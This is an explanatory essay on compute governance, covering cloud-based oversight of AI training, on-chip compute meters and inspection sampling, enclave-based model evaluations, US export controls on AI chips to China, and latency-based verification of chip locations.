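Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments regulate developers through these companies, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Cloud companies would keep records of who used how much compute, verify some of what customers say about their work, help protect models from theft, and sometimes cut off customers who broke the rules.

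A regulator can use the records to rule out most customers without looking at their code. An H100 at full speed would need almost 28 million hours to do 10^26 FLOP, so a customer who has rented fewer hours than that cannot have crossed the line. At 40% of peak speed, crossing it takes about 69 million hours. Only customers above 28 million hours need a closer look, and there can't be many of them.

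Biden's order began to put this into practice by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to American customers at the frontier, since a dangerous model could just as well come from a domestic company. The order they had hoped to build on was later revoked.

A customer could try to avoid notice by training for ten days with one cloud company, copying the partly trained weights to a second and finishing with a third. No company would supply more than about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of a 10^26 run. Because the three stages happen one after another, the customer wouldn't need a new method of training across distant sites. To catch this, a regulator would have to pool the companies' records and recognise the same customer behind different accounts. Heim and colleagues add that customers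 could move to countries with laxer rules, so they think the regulatory scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

The proposal is also least suited to the largest developers. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the companies that host them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies compute to itself. That closes the legal gap, but the company would then be keeping records on itself, and those are hardly better evidence than the developer's own report.

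### Telling training from other work

Billing records show how long a customer used the chips but not what the customer used them for. A company that serves a popular chatbot may use far more than 69 million chip-hours a year without training anything. Weather forecasters and physicists use AI chips too.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can often tell large training runs from inference using information they already have, without reading a customer's code or data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full load for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results in a regular rhythm. Inference for the public rises and falls with demand during the day, and the chips work in small groups that exchange little data with each other. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these patterns could be detected with written rules or with a machine-learning classifier trained on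 measurements from chips and network switches.

Classification works best on customers who aren't trying to disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could add irrelevant computation to make training look like something else. This costs money because it uses chips that could be training the model, but a developer determined to hide a run might well pay 10% or 20% extra. Classification is also limited to broad categories. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies can't check what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data.

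### A meter on the chip

Compute accounting measures usage on the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter that counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment. At the end of a reporting period, each chip signs its reading with its private key, and the regulator checks the signatures and adds up the readings. If the meter accurately counts the work the chip did, the regulator no longer has to guess utilisation.

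Choosing what to count is difficult. Clock cycles pass whether or not the chip is doing anything useful. Operations are closer to the legal definition, but an H100 can do about twice as many per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. California's law refers only to "integer or floating-point operations", without specifying their precision, so two developers could train similar models and report figures that differ by a factor of two.

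A regulator also can't tell from one chip's total which model the work went into. To add up the computing used in a training run, the regulator has to know which chips took part, and a developer might submit accurate readings from 60,000 chips and leave out the other 40,000. O'Gara and colleagues therefore pair the meter with proof of how a cluster is connected. An attacker could also attack the meter or the enclave around it.

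### Shavit's snapshots

The most complete proposal for catching a developer who lies predates the workshops. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system in which chips keep traces of what they train and inspectors examine a random sample of the chips.

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware would pause at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy that piece to the owner's storage. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in fake weights beforehand. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the copied data. It would either keep the hash in memory that the owner cannot rewrite or sign it and send it to a server the inspectors trust. The weights would stay with the owner, who couldn't later pass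 off different weights as the ones on the chip.

The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. When an inspector finds a hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Because the weights are millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run, Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false history that ends in exactly those weights. The scheme depends on this conjecture. Inspectors can't check a transcript by repeating the run, because that would take as much computing as the original, developers won't hand over their data, and small hardware differences mean that a second run wouldn't give identical numbers. They would need tests that expose a fake with a fraction of the computing and without seeing the developer's secrets.

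If the transcript proves accurate, an inspector could learn much more from it than the compute total, such as what kind of data the developer used or how much of the training was of a particular type. A cloud bill would not show these details.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip. If a fraction f of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors pick n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

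1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1%, each inspection has a 99% chance of missing the run. The chance of missing it 300 times in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 inspections catch the run about 95% of the time. This result depends heavily on the fraction of chips that took part, but hardly at all on the size of the stockpile if it is much larger than the sample. If only 0.1% of the chips took part, 300 inspections would catch the run about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need nearly 3,000 to get back to 95%.

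Shavit's own formula adjusts for chips that took part in the run but happened not to save a snapshot. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of saving at least one, so the fraction of chips that could reveal the run is 0.95 × f. This lowers the chance of detection in the first example only from 95.1% to 94.3%. He also works out f, the share of the company's chips used in the run, from the size of the run. A company with a million H100s that wants to do 10^26 FLOP in 30 days needs about 38,600 of them, or 3.9%, even at full speed, and 81 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of catching it. Spreading the run over more months with fewer chips barely helps the company avoid detection, because inspectors come back every month.

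Large runs are therefore much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit estimated that, at a company with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of detection would take about 60 inspections a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and nearly 3,000 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model that took 2.56 × 10^24. He also estimated that inspectors could watch for runs of about 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, with 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Those ten million chips equal 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

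The sampling calculation guarantees detection only for runs that reach about twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't show a violation. Inspectors could compensate by setting their internal threshold at half the legal one. The calculation also assumes a complete list of chips. If 5,000 chips are missing from the list, inspectors will never pick them, however many chips they sample, so Shavit's plan includes tracking chips from the factory. Many chips already sold lack the security features the plan needs. Other chips are used for climate modelling or small experiments, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training, so he would exempt some chips at first. Inspections can also come too late to stop copying. If inspectors find a forbidden model a month after training ended, the developer has had a month to copy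 it.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Shavit's transcripts and the finer checks on training data all require calculations on secrets that the other side may not see. Engineers have tried this, though for a different purpose, testing a finished model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The institute wanted to run test questions on a model without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute.

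GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential test. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a fake version of the same shape. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program, and both organisations read and approved the code. They could check by remote attestation that the enclave, which combined an H100 with a protected AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud, was running what they had agreed. The servers then sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted links. The enclave ran the test, sent the result only to the researcher, then shut down and erased what was left.

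The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The account also cites a slowdown of less than 5% for H100 enclaves, but that figure comes from earlier work. The pilot didn't measure the slowdown, and a five-question test on a tiny model couldn't have shown much about overhead at scale.

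The pilot used public assets, so it tested the procedure but not whether anyone would trust it with something valuable. A test of that trust came two years later. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google could not read. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test ran on a single H100 and that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

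AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with public components would have taken too long. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, which would not satisfy an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating. A government checking a company's compute total might also not accept a certificate from that company.

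These pilots partly address one of the four questions O'Gara and colleagues listed for this mechanism, whether enclaves and cryptographic proofs can work across many chips and machines. They show that one chip is enough to run a private test and that companies will put a real model into it. But leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step. The pilots don't address the other three questions, which are which measurements best identify and count AI work without slowing it down, how to keep those measurements reliable when the developer is trying to distort them, and how to verify a dataset when only some of the chips in a cluster handle the input data.

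### Reinforcement learning and inference

These methods may be measuring the wrong thing, because a growing share of compute goes to work other than the initial training on text. One large use is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Another is inference, including letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which can make it more capable without changing its weights. If progress comes mostly from these uses, a limit on the initial run will become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

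California's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the computing used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer therefore can't stay under it by cutting the original training short and doing more reinforcement learning afterwards.

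Measuring the total is harder, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which is inference. A classifier that looks for thousands of chips working in lockstep might classify the chips doing this as ones answering customers. Suppose a developer runs a million H100s for a year at 40% of peak speed and spends 90% of that compute on inference, the share Amazon's cloud division once gave for its machine-learning work. The inference comes to about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. If the developer labelled reinforcement learning equal to just 1% of that total as serving customers, it would hide more than 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass the threshold by itself.

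Shavit's snapshots might distinguish serving customers from reinforcement learning better than a meter or a bill. He suggests that firmware could also save the weights of models used for inference. A chip that serves customers should hold the same weights for weeks, whereas one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning has to load new weights whenever training updates the model. Inspectors should be able to tell which a chip is doing by comparing two of its snapshots, at least if they can match them to models the company has declared.

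None of this helps with a model that becomes dangerous because its owner lets it run for longer on each problem. Defenders of thresholds can answer that the number was only meant to identify developers who deserve a closer look, which should include testing what the model can do. The EU's rules partly work this way, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would go further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would base a company's duties on what its system can do and replace the three state laws with federal rules. But testing requires a model, and by the time one exists, the developer has already done the training that a threshold was supposed to flag in advance.

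## Have export controls kept advanced chips out of China?

Export controls avoid much of this measuring problem because officials act before any training begins and mainly need to know how fast a chip is and who is buying it. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to stop companies from openly selling their best AI chips to China, and it still bans sales there of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. But Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in Southeast Asia, and US investigators suspect that smugglers have taken others into China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese customers an older but still powerful chip, the H200.

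### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to sell a covered chip to a Chinese buyer has to apply to BIS for a licence. Until 2026 BIS reviewed these applications with a "presumption of denial", so a seller could expect a refusal.

The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, which was an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) summarises the revised rules, under which a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the original speed limit or a new limit on performance density, meaning speed relative to the chip's area. Without the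 density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each under the speed limit, into a machine as powerful as one built from restricted chips.

The speed measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Switching an H100 to 8-bit arithmetic doubles its operations per second, but its TPP stays about the same because each number has half as many bits.

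The 2023 rules also cover Chinese companies abroad. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The rules apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan too, since those depend on American technology.

Other controls aim at China's ability to make its own chips. They have restricted sales of manufacturing equipment since 2022, and in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December package was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hamper its domestic chip industry.

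### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a worldwide licensing system for chips, known as the AI diffusion rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to Allied rationing in the First World War. The rule would have given the United States and 18 allies almost unlimited access to chips, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes none. Countries in between, such as India, Poland and Israel, would have had national caps.

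A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, exempt from the caps, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

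The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS never enforced it. It took eighteen months to issue a replacement. In the meantime, some people in the industry were unsure which older rules still applied, including whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS stated in guidance at the end of May 2026 that they could not, and that its 2023 requirement had never lapsed (Quartz, 2026).

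### Approvals and deliveries

The H200 policy began with a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what sellers shipped to American customers for domestic use, which could still have given China a third of the two countries' combined supply. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

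The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the H200 was six times as powerful as the other American chips that China could buy and far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip (FDD, 2026).

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish the records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts.

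An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the approved chips come to a little over 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. That is a small share, but a lot of chips for a single developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba to buy 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. At 40% of peak speed, Alibaba's chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days.

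Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The released documents, which stop in May, mark the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports.

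Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the reported number of chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If those were all H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales or the reported number is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason.

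But even 10,000 H200s, running at 40% of peak speed for about two months, could do as much computation as GPT-4's training required.

### Renting chips abroad

For much of this period, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The 2023 rules barred exports "for" a Chinese company but didn't expressly mention selling it computing time.

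BIS now maintains that the ban always covered rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that computing services fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over them. A data-centre operator could cite both facts in a court challenge to the new policy.

That policy took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would take more than a year to do 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to do 10^26.

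This limit is harder to evade than one on total computation, which a customer can get around by moving a half-trained model from one cloud company to the next. BIS limits how many chips the customer can use at once, so moving doesn't make the run any faster. The customer could rent 750 chips from each of twenty data centres and train across all of them, but the links between sites are slow. BIS also counts data centres that share a workload as one, so the customer would have to hide the connection. Running a finished model within the limit is much easier than training one.

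The rule also makes data centres check their customers. Exporters have to keep records of those checks, and if a data centre can't or won't say who owns its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to do much the same. The threat of losing access to chips may persuade foreign operators to comply more effectively than a reporting duty would have.

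BIS exempts computing that a Chinese company uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Using the exemption requires filing a notice with BIS. The same chips can train a language model, so officials will need a way to tell the two uses apart.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

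The bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Jefferies' figure covers more than rentals to Chinese companies, but even a fraction of it would exceed Nvidia's recent licensed sales to China. If so, the rental route mattered far more than the H200 deal. BIS left the rental route open for three years after closing the route through foreign subsidiaries.

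### Megaspeed and the problem of counting smuggled chips

Smuggled chips, unlike rented ones, leave the country that imported them. The most prominent suspected smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. According to a joint Commerce and Justice statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the authorities opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

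The case became a scandal in late October 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues write that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later after Trump lobbied the board. China calls the spying accusation groundless.

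On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, so their suppliers need licences they are unlikely to get. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. One of the six was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Malaysian business had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many chips, if any, went to China.

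Any total for smuggled chips is partly guesswork, because no official registry shows who holds each chip after its first sale. Trade statistics don't help much, since they record a chip as an import to Malaysia whether a data centre there rents it to a Chinese company or a smuggler later sends it to Shenzhen.

Better local records could separate them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site has imported 20,000 H100s, enough to draw 25 megawatts, but uses only 5 megawatts, most of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector would have good reason to visit.

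### The defence bill

As of 5 December 2026, Congress is close to writing several controls into law, which would make it harder for a president to loosen them. Party leaders plan to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. The final text was due within days. Both chambers still have to vote on it, and Trump has to sign it.

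The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, described the ban as permanent. Under either description, the ban seems to leave room for licensed sales of the H200, which is a generation older. The bill also limits remote access, which could settle the doubts about BIS's authority over rented chips. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January to approve an earlier version, which gave Congress 30 days to review certain licences before they took effect.

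The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines. Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs* reports a House committee's finding that Chinese firms legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. American, Dutch and Japanese rules differed, so a Dutch or Japanese company could sell to a Chinese factory that American companies had to refuse. The bill would give US officials a period to negotiate with allies, then direct the officials to apply American rules to foreign suppliers. An earlier text would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.

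Previous attempts have failed at this stage. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia led a lobbying effort that removed a measure to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. This time the White House asked for the remote-access provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, though Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills.

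### Self-reliance and bargaining power

Supporters of the controls can point to the 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell to China. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. At that rate Huawei would need about three years to supply the number requested, and the H200 is a better chip than Huawei's. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but they would have had little reason to apply if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful.

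The former congressman draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's figures. The company's shipments were up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost market share. He compares this with a rule he voted for in 1998, which controlled exports of American commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears that customers who adopt Chinese chips and their software won't return to American suppliers.

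Huawei's growth is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because demand for AI chips is rising so fast that Huawei could have grown this quickly without export controls. Nvidia's quarterly revenue also doubled in a year, from $57 billion to $115.8 billion, while it was selling very little to China. Chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, partly because China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. But Chinese companies are trying hard, and bought $38 billion of equipment, though they may be stockpiling some of it in case Congress passes the controls it is now considering.

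The H200 deal offered a partial test of the self-reliance argument. Kessler had defended the sales as good for the "American technology ecosystem". If American restrictions were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened that drive. Instead the Chinese government held back most of the H200s to reduce its dependence on the United States. Opponents of controls can reasonably answer that after three years of bans, no government would want to rely on a supply that Washington could cut off again. On that view, selling chips now can't undo the damage done in 2022. This answer makes the self-reliance argument hard to test and also weakens the case for selling H200s.

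Some of Trump's allies object instead that fixed rules give away bargaining power. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying the OVERWATCH bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States against China. Mast, who sponsored the bill, replied that he would advise the president not to sell H200s at all. Chips can be used in bargaining, and Trump decided to allow the sales after a summit, but the concession is worth less when Beijing won't let most of the chips in. The November rule on rentals may have hurt Beijing more, judging by the countermeasures China's Ministry of Commerce promised.

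Comparing the best Chinese and American AI models wouldn't settle the dispute. Chinese developers could train on rented American chips, so a small gap might reflect the rental loophole as much as the strength of China's own industry. Developers also learn from each other's published work and need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. A chip shortage might first limit how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which testing its best model wouldn't reveal.

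### Lessons for other kinds of compute governance

Sastry and colleagues called compute excludable, and the record on new chips supports this. BIS refused most requests for years, and Chinese officials kept hundreds of thousands of chips waiting in Hong Kong. It is much harder to control a chip once it has been sold, or to stop someone from using it over the internet. Compute has also been harder to count in practice than in theory. The number of exports BIS had approved became known only through an unusual act by a congressional committee, and the number delivered is still uncertain.

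Many of the gaps came from decisions and delays in Washington. BIS withdrew the diffusion rule before it had a replacement, and it added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed announcement. Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened in July, according to Legis1, while asking Congress for another $215 million. Better chips would not have fixed these problems, and a government that wants to monitor training runs would also need staff and steady political support.

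The controls don't test whether governing compute makes AI safer. BIS uses them to keep Chinese companies from building military and intelligence tools, and it does not require buyers to show that their models are safe. Chinese buyers also have strong reasons to evade the rules. A company that trains models in California has less to gain from hiding its chips and much more to lose, because American officials can inspect its buildings and take it to court.

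## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can prove that it is close to a server by answering a message from that server very quickly. A slow answer proves almost nothing, and nobody can force a chip to answer. But the method lets an honest owner show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, and investigators can use it to decide which owners to visit first. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the pending defence package, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips.

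### Timing a reply

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked out how the idea could apply to AI chips. Most later proposals build on its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne.

The method needs a landmark, which is an ordinary server whose location the regulator has confirmed. The landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends it a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

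This is remote attestation with a clock added, so an owner can't store old answers on a computer beside the landmark. A relay near the landmark doesn't help either, because the number still has to travel to wherever the key is.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal travels faster. If the reply arrives after a round-trip time t, the signal has covered the distance d to the chip twice, so 2d cannot exceed the speed of light c multiplied by t. Therefore

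d ≤ c × t / 2

This comes to 150 km for each millisecond on the clock.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and officials suspect the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Light needs about 17 milliseconds for the 5,200 km round trip. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 km of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen, whatever the owner has done to the network. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in under 13 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the mainland.

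If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a slow connection. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York by way of Munich and Helsinki, though the direct distance is about 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 133 milliseconds could have come from anywhere.

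Network congestion can only add delay, so landmarks can send perhaps 20 messages in a row and keep the fastest time. The time the chip spends computing its signature also makes it seem farther away. These unintentional delays make it harder for a chip to prove it is nearby, but they don't help a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Singapore.

### Why not GPS?

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which summarises an IEEE Spectrum article, compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My, the feature that locates a lost phone. The comparison is a little misleading. A phone that uses GPS calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so a regulator would have to trust the report. With a timed reply, the regulator's own server measures how long the chip takes to answer.

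GPS is also easy to fake. According to IAPS, one team of researchers did it with about $200 of equipment, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Chips would need an antenna, and the metal and radio noise in a data centre would often block the signal. Methods that infer a location from an internet address or nearby phone masts need less equipment, but IAPS cites an attack on one of them that cost under $120.

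Satellite positioning may still be useful as a second check. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign some of their signals, which makes them harder to fake, and a data centre near a forbidden country could install an antenna to receive them.

### How many landmarks?

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the vacuum speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. IAPS uses the fibre speed in its main example, which gives a tighter limit on the chip's distance than the vacuum speed would. In the example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip was within 4,848 km of Osaka,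 and officials would have a reason to investigate.

The Tokyo result assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A signal sent by radio or by laser between satellites could travel faster, though IAPS thinks this would take a lot of effort and that converting the signal at each end might cancel the gain. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same 9.3 milliseconds allows a distance of about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo could no longer prove that the chip isn't in Shanghai.

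IAPS tried the vacuum limit on real network timings and found that chips at their declared locations would often fail, perhaps more than half the time. Inspecting after every failure would be unworkable. But chips in one building share a connection, so they will mostly pass or fail together, and adding one landmark in the right city (Tokyo, in the example) could fix the problem for thousands of them.

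IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. North America, Africa or Western Europe would need only a few each, while East Asia might need one for every large city. Finding out where the chip is takes many more. An undated design paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based on interviews with seven professors, cites research that located devices in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. Similar precision in the United States took 450 landmarks.

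Either network would be cheap by industry standards. IAPS estimated that its scheme would cost under $1 million for set-up and several years of maintenance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that annual range is about 15 minutes of Nvidia's revenue.

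### Cheating the clock

An owner can slow a chip's reply, for instance by sending it over a longer route. If a regulator only wants to know whether the chip is near a landmark, the delay makes it fail the test and attracts attention. But if the regulator locates the chip by combining distances from several landmarks, an owner who delays some replies more than others can shift its apparent location. In one experiment described by IAPS, delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km, which is a good reason not to put landmarks in China.

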